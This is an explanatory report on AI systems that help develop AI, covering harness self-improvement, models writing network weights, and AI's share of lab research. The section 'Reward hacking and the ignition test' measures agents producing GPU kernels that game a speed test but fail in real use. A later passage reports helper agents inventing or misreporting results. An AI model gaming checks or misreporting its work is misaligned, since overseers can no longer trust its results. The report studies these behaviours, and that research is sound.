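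| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ (start) | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, which show how much the averages might vary by chance. Both later agents clearly beat AIDE₀ on all four tests, so the gains were not just a product of the grading. The results against the human-built agent are more mixed. AIDE₈₅ is far ahead of it on ALE-Bench, but even AIDE₀ did about as well as the human-built agent there. AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent are practically equal on FML-Bench, and the gap between them on MLE-Bench is about as large as its uncertainty.

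The weather result is striking because the task was unfamiliar, though it is only one task. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ both found the same kind of change to the model's numerical method in all three attempts, while AIDE₀ and the human-built agent came close in at most one attempt each. The second half of the run brought little benefit outside ALE-Bench, since AIDE₄₇ did as well as AIDE₈₅ on the other three tests.

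A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench with a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final harness, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original one. The final harness helped less on MLE-Bench, where its effect with Fable 5 was within the margin of error.

### Reward hacking and the ignition test

Selecting agents by their scores could have favoured *reward hacking*, raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this with a kind of task that the run had not included. Each agent had to speed up kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor, and saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 2 per cent faster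 by itself but either lost over half of that speed-up in real use or crashed.

By this measure, AIDE₀ hacked in 55 per cent of 38 cases, AIDE₄₇ and the human-built agent each in 39 per cent, and AIDE₈₅ in 32 per cent. The decline is encouraging, and nobody had selected for it, but AIDE₈₅ hacked in only about three fewer cases than the human-built agent. The measure also can't distinguish a trick from an honest optimisation that fails in real use. One possible cause of the decline is a reminder, which AIDE₈₅ adds to every prompt for code, that hidden data will decide the score and that robust solutions are better. The experiment did not establish which of the rewrites reduced the hacking.

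The *ignition test* checks whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. If it is, using it in the outer loop should speed up later progress. Srikanth and colleagues had AIDE₄₇ and the human-built agent each do three 50-step runs of rewriting, starting from AIDE₄₇. The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ doing the rewriting and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The runs with AIDE₄₇ got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive. They also say that doing enough further runs to settle the question would cost too much.

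AIDE₄₇ can take over the outer loop without obvious harm, which goes further than the main run. It is still unknown whether AIDE₄₇ speeds up the loop, and a claim that self-improvement compounds would need evidence that it does.

### Training the model that makes the proposals

AIDE² improves the code around a model. Another approach, used in *Frontis-MA1* (2026), is to run a similar search and train the model on what it finds. Researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University made the model, also called Frontis-MA1, by training an existing language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to be better at machine-learning engineering.

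The model learned four operations: drafting a program, improving one, debugging one, and crossover, which combines two programs. Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate programs that had scored well. In reinforcement learning, it wrote new programs, a computer ran them, and their scores served as rewards. The paper summarises both stages as reducing

L(θ) = −E[w(s) log g(p | τ, a, c)]

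Here θ is the model's weights, and g is the probability that the model writes program *p*, given the task τ, the operation *a* and the context *c*, such as earlier programs and their results. The program's score is *s*, and w(s) determines how strongly the model learns from that program. Lowering L makes successful programs more likely. Zoph and Le's controller learned on the same principle, but it started with random weights, while Frontis-MA1 could already write programs when this training began.

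The training required many tasks that could be scored automatically. The researchers assembled 5,758, mostly from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning data sets and competitions. Their software turned the source material into tasks, checked that the scoring worked, and used a language model to filter out trivial or faulty tasks. Earlier AI therefore helped choose the training tasks as well as supplying the starting weights.

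The researchers tested the trained model on MLE-Bench Lite, a subset of the MLE-Bench competitions. The model had 12 hours per task on one graphics card, limited to 12 gigabytes of memory. In the same harness, the original model's medal average was 39.39 per cent and the trained model's was 60.61 per cent. With an improved search and general advice drawn from earlier experience, the average rose to 71.21 per cent, higher than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its own coding harness. A second, older Qwen model improved by a similar amount, from 34.85 to 53.03 per cent.

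Another set of tests, NatureBench Lite, measures how often a system matches the best known result. Replacing the original model with the trained one in the same harness raised this rate from 50 to 70 per cent. Replacing another harness with the new one, while keeping the same model, raised it from 20 to 50 per cent. On this test, the new harness helped more than the trained model.

Frontis-MA1 writes programs that train other models, so it literally builds AI. However, the models it builds are small and specialised, unlike Frontis-MA1. The paper says that recursive self-improvement would require each new system to keep improving the process that makes its successors, and presents its work as a step towards that.

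### Writing weights without training

All the systems so far use a training program to choose individual weights. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, could choose the weights of small networks itself. Their blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, describes eight experiments in which Astra read, edited or wrote weights.

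In one experiment, Astra received the rules and code of simple video games and wrote networks to play them. It had no examples and no tools, so it could neither run code nor try out its networks. The Breakout network has 20,486 weights, which Astra produced in a single reply. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment within days. The table gives the scores of the written networks and of the networks that MIT's researchers trained by reinforcement learning, as Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists them:

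| Game | Written by Astra (MIT) | Written by Astra (Turing Institute) | Trained for 100 million steps | Trained for 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 514, 550 and 307 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 26 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 66 on average | 25.8 | 55.2 |

Astra's advantage on Breakout is very large, but the trained networks it beat were probably weak. Goworek and colleagues cite an earlier study where a carefully tuned version of the same training method scored about 679, though perhaps under different conditions. With longer training, the MIT networks beat Astra's on Seaquest and, slightly, on Asterix.

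Astra might have reproduced a Breakout network from its training data. To rule this out, Goworek and colleagues made two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The network for normal Breakout scored almost nothing on them, while the networks Astra wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could also write working networks, but in five of nine runs it used its entire output allowance on reasoning before writing any weights.

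### Networks as compiled programs

Astra seems to work out a strategy as a set of rules and then translate the rules into weights, much as a compiler translates code. A unit in a network can act as a switch if its weights are large. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 1000x − 500) outputs 500 if x is 1 and 0 if x is 0. Other units can combine these switches into more complicated rules.

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's Breakout network are nonzero. Some units track which way the ball is moving, others predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to translate the network back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers checked.

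This helps explain the result and shows its limits. Most networks do jobs for which nobody can write down good rules, such as recognising handwriting. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that identifies handwritten digits, without giving it any images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6 per cent correct, where guessing would give about 10 per cent. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82.0 per cent, and ordinary training of the same network gives 96.7 per cent. Astra had therefore put some knowledge of digits into the weights, but far less than a simple training program gets from examples.

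Even in the games, translating the rules into weights lowered the scores. Astra's networks scored only half to two-thirds as high as the Python programs it wrote for the same games. Earlier models could write good programs for some of these games but not good networks, which suggests that the new ability is translating rules into weights.

The largest network Astra wrote from scratch plays Go on a small board and has about 1.5 million weights. Astra could use Python for this network, so it could fill in many weights with a few lines of code. Without trial games, Astra's network beat two small trained networks. After 50 batches of trial games, it also beat a network of the same size that had trained on 20 million games. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same kind of task without trial games. Claude's network won between 85 and 94 per cent of its games against each of three opponents, but those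 opponents were much weaker than the ones MIT used.

### Repairing a language model

Astra also edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with about 800 million weights. It often repeated itself until it ran out of space, without giving an answer. This happened in 85 of 96 initial attempts, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Astra could use Python and run the model on a limited number of practice problems. Astra traced the repetition to signals from two of the model's layers and weakened them by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total.

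The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, then rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The share of its answers that hit the length limit fell from 93.0 to 33.1 per cent. The same approach hardly helped another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself and whose score rose from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent at best. According to IT之家, the MIT researchers concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle to abilities a model already has, but may not be able to create new ones.

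Kundu's replication of this experiment supports their conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the same model's score from 6.7 to as much as 58.1 per cent by changing how likely the model was to produce the word "Wait" and the marker that ends its reasoning, and by making its choice of words more random. The added randomness alone accounted for about a third of the gain in mathematics. These changes were quite different from the edit in the original experiment but had a similar effect, as one would expect if both simply stopped the model from repeating itself.

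A successful edit also doesn't prove that the editor understood the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a model may find an edit by searching for whatever raises the score. Tests of reading alone give mixed results. Astra identified the game from the weights in all the original experiments, but the inputs carried labels such as "obstacles", and the first layer is practically a map of the board. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed how the games worked. For instance, it did not notice which action hits the moles in Whac-A-Mole. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on larger networks of 3,457.

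Writing out a large model's weights would also be slow. In the most compact format Kundu measured, Claude needed about 2.6 tokens (short pieces of text) per weight. At that rate, even the small Qwen model, with 800 million weights, would take about two billion tokens. Code can set many weights at once, as in the Go network, but only if the weights follow a pattern the language model can describe.

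The post led to speculation that an AI might soon rewrite its own weights. The Hindustan Times notes that the networks Astra repaired are still thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford University AI researcher not involved in the work, says in the same article that he thinks a full understanding of the largest models is a long way off. He says Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. The evidence fits his explanation but doesn't prove it. Kundu found that every controller Claude wrote or repaired was a known textbook design, and Goworek and colleagues suspect that training on programming tasks and research papers played a part. But Goworek's group says that few people have tried to write weights by hand, so Astra can't have had many examples to copy.

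### What each system takes as given

The table compares these systems with AutoML-Zero:

| System | What it changes | Trained model it relies on | What people or other software supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | a learning algorithm | none | list of operations, image tasks, accuracy test |
| Autoresearch | a single piece of work | a language model | the starting version and a score |
| AlphaEvolve | a population of programs | a language model | the problem and a score |
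| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's own code | a language model | programming tasks and their tests |
| AIDE² | the harness of a research agent | Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash | three kinds of task, private data, grading formula |
| Frontis-MA1 | the weights of the model that writes programs | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,758 tasks with automatic scoring |
| Astra's written networks | the weights of a small network | GPT-6 Astra | the network's size and shape, rules and code of the game |

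People also supplied the computers and decided how much each system could use them.

All of the newer systems need earlier AI, because they rely on a trained model to propose changes. With random changes instead, the loop would still run, but it would need vastly more attempts. AutoML-Zero could make that many attempts because its tiny programs were quick to test. AIDE² rewrites a complex program and needs many runs to grade each version, so a search that mostly produced broken programs would be impractical.

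None of these systems sets its own standard for what counts as better, either. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system works towards a fixed outside test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the test or the means of improvement. They put nearly all the work they survey in the first group. AIDE² changes part of the means by rewriting how an agent searches, but people fixed the formula that selects which agent to keep.

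Astra's networks are evidence against the idea that a system that builds AI can be made without earlier AI, even though they might look like the strongest case of AI building AI. A simple training program normally produces a network's weights, but Astra chose these weights itself, which required one of the most capable models in existence.

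## How much of AI development AI does now

Each system in the previous section works on one piece of AI development, such as a harness or a small network. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, takes far more work, from buying chips to deciding which ideas to test in a large training run. AI already does a great deal of this work, but its share varies sharply by stage.

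### Who does what

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on using AI to develop AI, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides the research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and collect data. AI was most useful for the engineers' work, especially coding.

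By 30 November 2026, the date of the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI was doing some of the scientists' work. Agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The table applies this division to each stage:

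| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | nothing that a company has disclosed | choose the research agenda and the budget |
| Choosing questions | proposes ideas in some projects | decide which ideas to pursue |
| Preparing data | filters data, writes practice tasks, grades answers | decide what the data should teach |
| Writing code | writes most new code at several companies | say what the code should do and review it |
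| Running experiments | sets up, monitors and repairs them | allocate computing time |
| Judging results | scores answers and criticises drafts | decide which results to build on |
| Large-scale training | helps with code, monitoring and some later training | decide what to train and when |
| Chips and power | helps with some engineering, such as chip design | make chips, build data centres, supply electricity |

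Existing AI models help prepare the data used to train new ones. One company employee who attended the CSET workshop was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model automatically. Later models would train on them, and he could never have made so many by himself. Developers also use language models on a huge scale to filter training data and grade new models' answers.

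AI has changed the physical stages of AI development the least. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports leaked remarks by Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liang told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, but that Huawei could give him only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Better code can get more out of each chip, but it can't increase the number Huawei supplies.

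In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This finding covers only disclosed systems, and companies often use new models internally before releasing them. They also point out that nobody systematically reports how much of the work AI does, how much computing time goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements began as an AI's idea.

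### What the laboratories measure

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared programs) in May 2026. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the share was under 5 per cent before the company released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, and code output per person has since grown eightfold.

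These figures measure how much code AI writes, which doesn't show how many of the decisions it makes. Compilers have written practically all machine code for decades without designing the software. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and that Anthropic's developers have to check the result line by line because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work.

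Anthropic describes the same difference in terms of seniority. A new employee gets a specific task, such as fixing an export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. A line of code counts the same towards the 80 per cent figure whether Claude was given a specific task or worked out the approach itself.

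Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, meaning that Claude did most of the work while people supervised. This measure of who led the work is more informative than a count of code, but Anthropic chose the categories and acknowledged that its own models did the rating. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress, because one good decision about what to train can matter more than a hundred routine experiments.

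The AI Security Institute (2026) collected newer figures for a letter of 29 November to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia's report on the letter, AI plays a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work, but the company has not yet recorded a case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself. Many of the letter's statistics are based on the developers' own estimates.

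OpenAI describes its progress in job titles rather than percentages. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported at the time that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

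OpenAI also tracks how much its researchers use agents. According to Inc. Russia, the average researcher now manages nearly six eight-hour days of agent work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay in September, not counting shares. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to about 150 dollars in June and roughly 600 dollars by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

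Spending shows that researchers find agents worth using, or at least worth trying, but a researcher who discards five of the six days' work has spent as much as one who keeps it all. None of these measures shows how much faster research is going. However, thezvi's *AI #193* reports that Anthropic has warned prospective investors that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

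### Two research questions without published answers

Independent tests mostly cover the lower-level tasks of AI research. Toner and colleagues divide these tasks into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction. In January 2026 they knew of benchmarks (standard tests) for engineering and experiments but none for ideas or direction. Ideas are hard to score automatically, and a question with a published answer is a poor test for a model that may have read the answer.

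Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoid both problems with a method they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's original authors to review what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The Personas paper is about how the characters a language model can take on are structured and how well people can control them. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. The task was to design a way to detect when new data differ from the data the model was given.

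The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. For each question it had:

- six days, made up of an original deadline of five days and a one-day extension;
- 3,000 dollars to spend on running the model, and further credit for graphics processors;
- its own computer and full access to the web;
- helper agents, one of which saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would;
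- three outside reviewing tools that also run on AI.

The original authors helped set these budgets so they would be large enough for the question. People stepped in three times, to repair a fault in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline, and to ask for a rewrite because the first versions were almost unreadable.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of GPU time. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators for predictions about this before the experiment, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents were also fairly honest. They dropped attractive claims when the results contradicted them, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a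 helper had invented or misreported a result.

Their first ideas were also good, and both reviewers noticed that these resembled the approaches they had tried early on themselves. The Personas agent made a small discovery that interested the authors. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, and the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

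The agents ran into trouble when their first experiments failed. They tested their ideas on small data sets, many of them artificial or picked by hand, and dropped each idea as soon as a test went badly. They tried the most ambitious idea first, so they ended up with the weakest. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, though it had more than a hundred hours left. It argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

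Criticism didn't help much. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the points human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing a better experiment. Both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Both papers also ran over the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have gotten them rejected.

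The original authors gave the Personas paper a 2 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, a lack of new contributions and very dense writing, none of which more computing time would have fixed.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, to check that OpenClaw hadn't caused the problems. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a realistic data set. But it spent most of its $3,000 trying out ideas, which left little to test the best one properly, and the money ran out in just over two days. Its paper had much the same faults.

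In another attempt, Claude Fable 5 was asked to improve the harness using the records of earlier trial runs. It made large changes based on a single run, and none of them solved the main problems. AIDE² had succeeded at a similar job, but its outer agent received a grade for every version it tried. Fable 5 had to work out for itself what had gone wrong, which takes the kind of judgement that the research agents also lacked.

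Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases could explain a low score for a decent paper, but probably not faults such as the missing evidence and the ignored page limit. It is even less certain how long the result will hold. Trial runs went noticeably worse when the model did not reason before answering, so the model's ability matters, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

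It is also unclear how much AI development depends on research like this. If most progress comes from raising scores on well-defined tests, agents could take over much of the work even if they never write a good conference paper.

### The AI Scientist

The second version of The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, generates an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025 three of its papers went through peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers did not know which papers came from an AI. One of the three scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand.

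Workshops are much less selective than the conferences that host them, and this one accepted about 70 per cent of submissions. At that rate, at least one of three papers would be accepted 97 per cent of the time. The result shows that the system could write a paper that passed for an ordinary workshop submission, which was new in 2025, but it doesn't show that the system could match good researchers.

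Peer review is also an unreliable test. In two experiments, the organisers of NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the papers accepted in the first. Because AI-generated papers are cheap to produce, a company could submit dozens and announce only the successes. Sakana disclosed all three of its attempts, so its result doesn't have this second problem.

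The results of the two tests are therefore more consistent than they seem. Reviewers who had a few hours passed one in three AI papers at a lenient workshop, while experts who knew the question thoroughly judged two AI papers by the standards of a top conference and rejected both.

### Five levels of self-improvement

A group from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other Chinese institutions has proposed a scale for how much of its own improvement an AI controls. Their paper, *The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan and colleagues, September 2026), has not been through peer review. Its five levels, put together from CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), are:

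1. *Execution*: the AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed.
2. *Strategy*: it chooses how to improve.
3. *Experience*: it works out what new information or practice it needs and gets it.
4. *Adaptation*: it adjusts to changes after people have put it to use.
5. *Inherited improvement*: it keeps refining the methods of improvement themselves, and its successors inherit them.

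A chatbot that corrects one of its answers is not on the scale, because the scale covers only improvements that outlast the task and pass to later systems.

Level 1 is now routine. It includes using a model to filter training data according to fixed instructions, and training Frontis-MA1 with a procedure designed entirely by people.

A system called A-Evolve-Training reaches level 2. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, it tried different ways of training a language model with 30 billion weights and used the results to plan its next experiments. The model's test scores rose modestly over four rounds. AIDE² is also at level 2, because its outer agent chose what to rewrite but could not choose the tasks or the grading.

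There are fewer examples of level 3. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a system that builds up reusable skills for robots and other agents with bodies. The paper places the system at the first three levels and expressly does not claim the fifth. It calls a gain self-improvement only if there is a control line to compare it with, a sensible rule that would disqualify many looser claims.

Current systems reach level 4 only in part. Toner and colleagues noted in January that a model can use what it learned in training and what a particular task provides, but can't go on accumulating skills as people do. Some agents now get round this by keeping notes, though this doesn't change their weights. The Chinese company MiniMax, for example, says that its 2.7 model could update its memory and build up skills while running training experiments.

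Level 5 also has a small-scale example. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes HyperAgents, a system in which the part that makes the improvements can also rewrite itself. Its developers tested whether this helps with designing rewards to teach a simulated four-legged robot. Over five runs of each kind, the median score was 0.372 when the improving part could rewrite itself and 0.213 when it stayed fixed. The developers then stopped the evolved version from changing further and moved it to a quite different task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. It still produced an improvement of 0.630, while the original version produced none.

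This is better evidence for level 5 than AIDE²'s inconclusive ignition test. As Duan and colleagues use the terms, a loop has *structural* recursion, roughly, if the improver can change itself, and *effective* recursion only if the changes make it a better improver. HyperAgents seems to have both, at least on these tasks.

An older experiment comes close to level 5 without any earlier AI. The program that adjusts the weights in training, called an optimiser, can itself be a small network. In 2021 Luke Metz and colleagues started with optimisers whose weights were random and had them train one another. As the optimisers got better, their own training went faster. But people had written the procedure around them, and an optimiser only improves training and doesn't produce new designs.

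A system can therefore rank high on this scale without being very capable. A tiny optimiser can help improve itself, while the most capable models mostly carry out work that people have planned. Across a whole company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, AI works largely at levels 1 and 2, because people still decide what to build and which results count.

### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to expect an AI to start generating better and better AIs by itself. He pointed out that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. The hard part is doing the research for a more powerful successor without relying on human expertise and physical infrastructure. In his view, an AI would have to improve its training and hardware and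 test the results exhaustively in the real world.

The shadow evaluations support him on expertise, and Liang's shortage of chips supports him on hardware. But some self-improvement could happen without meeting all his conditions. An AI that finds better training methods can produce a better successor on the same chips, just as people have often trained better models on existing hardware. It would need new hardware only when software gains ran out, and nobody knows how far away that point is.

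Real-world testing slows some fields much more than others. A computer can test a program in seconds, but robots need physical trials and new drugs need trials in patients. Duan and colleagues likewise see a fairly clear path for software engineering and greater obstacles for robotics and scientific discovery. They also accept that people may have to confirm that each generation is better, and that the effort is pointless if developing and testing a successor costs more than the successor is worth.

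AISI takes the possibility of AI self-improvement without human involvement more seriously than Bentley does. In its November letter, AISI said this "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, doubts there will be a clear moment when AI stops depending on people. She told Live Science that the five levels describe a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model that people built.

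## What new models take from older ones, faults included

Until a few years ago, people supplied almost everything that went into a language model. As Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, recall, people wrote the text, devised the rules for filtering it and judged the results. Existing models now do part of all this work, so a new model can pick up abilities, habits and faults from them. An earlier model can influence a new one in five ways:

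- *Filtering*: it reads candidate training text and discards what looks poor or harmful.
- *Writing*: it produces synthetic examples, such as mathematics problems with solutions, or practice tasks.
- *Grading*: it scores the new model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- *Distillation*: the new model, called the student, trains to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher.
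- *Code*: it writes some of the programs that run the training.

Distillation is the most direct way for a new model to take from an older one, because the new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of the older one (the teacher). According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the major companies routinely use their largest models as teachers for smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly distilled its models. Code is probably the least direct way, since a training program seldom determines what the model should say, although a mistake in it can still spoil the result.

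### A language model from 1930

Talkie shows how hard it has become to keep earlier AI out of a new model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on English text from before 1931. Its developers wanted a model that knows nothing of the modern world, so they had good reason to avoid modern AI.

Training talkie on text published before 1931 required digital copies, because everything from that period was published on paper. Older software for reading scanned pages makes many mistakes. Models trained on its transcriptions performed only 30 per cent as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple clean-up rules raised this to about 70 per cent. Modern AI transcribes more accurately, but it sometimes inserted modern facts into the old texts. A small program that looks for telltale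 sequences of words removed most documents from the wrong period but missed some, and talkie can still give some details of the Second World War.

This training taught talkie to continue a text, but not to hold a conversation. The developers added that ability in three stages. They first trained it on questions and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, which required no modern chat data. Next, talkie answered synthetic requests, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. Finally, talkie trained on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6.

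In the second stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Some of that gain may reflect Claude's preferences, since the same model did the training and the final rating. After this stage, a smaller version of talkie answered in the list format of popular web articles, which it is very unlikely to have learned from etiquette manuals. Levine and colleagues hope that later versions of talkie can do the judging themselves.

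### Systems that started without earlier models

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. Its network started with random weights and played against itself. For each move, a search program used the network to explore possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen without the search. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network guided the next round of games. According to Transformer, AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, though it used thousands of specialised chips.

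AlphaZero trained entirely on AI output, but only its own, starting from a network with random weights. This worked because the rules of chess determine who won even when both sides play badly, while there is no comparable rule for deciding whether an essay is good.

The early language models got their knowledge from people. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and voted for, so human readers did most of the filtering. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI also used a simple trained classifier to pick out better pages. To turn such models into assistants, OpenAI paid people to write sample answers and rank the models' attempts. These models depended on earlier software, but not on an earlier language model. Today's models therefore depend on older ones in much the same way as Rust's compiler, which needs an older version of itself although the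 first version did not.

### Could people rebuild a frontier model without AI?

Nobody could rebuild the same model. Its weights depend on the particular examples and grades that earlier models produced, and removing those would give different weights. A model of equal ability is a more reasonable goal, and people have a substitute for each thing that earlier models do:

| Work of earlier models | Substitute | Main cost |
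|---|---|---|
| Filtering text | simple rules, and people who check samples | poorer text, so more computation |
| Writing examples and tasks | experts | time, and a shortage of experts in some fields |
| Grading answers | ordinary programs where they can check an answer, people elsewhere | wages |
| Teaching small models | training them directly on human text | more computation for the same ability |
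| Writing code | programmers | time |

The cost of grading depends mostly on who does it. Suppose training requires 10 million grades. If each takes two minutes and graders earn 40 dollars an hour, the work costs about 13 million dollars and occupies 167 people for a year. That is little compared with the tens of billions of dollars that AI companies spend on computing. If each answer instead takes an expert an hour, at 200 dollars, the work costs 2 billion dollars and occupies 5,000 experts for a year. The grading must also be redone whenever the developers change what they want to grade.

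Reinforcement learning needs no grades from people or earlier models when an ordinary program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics. People would still have to write the problems.

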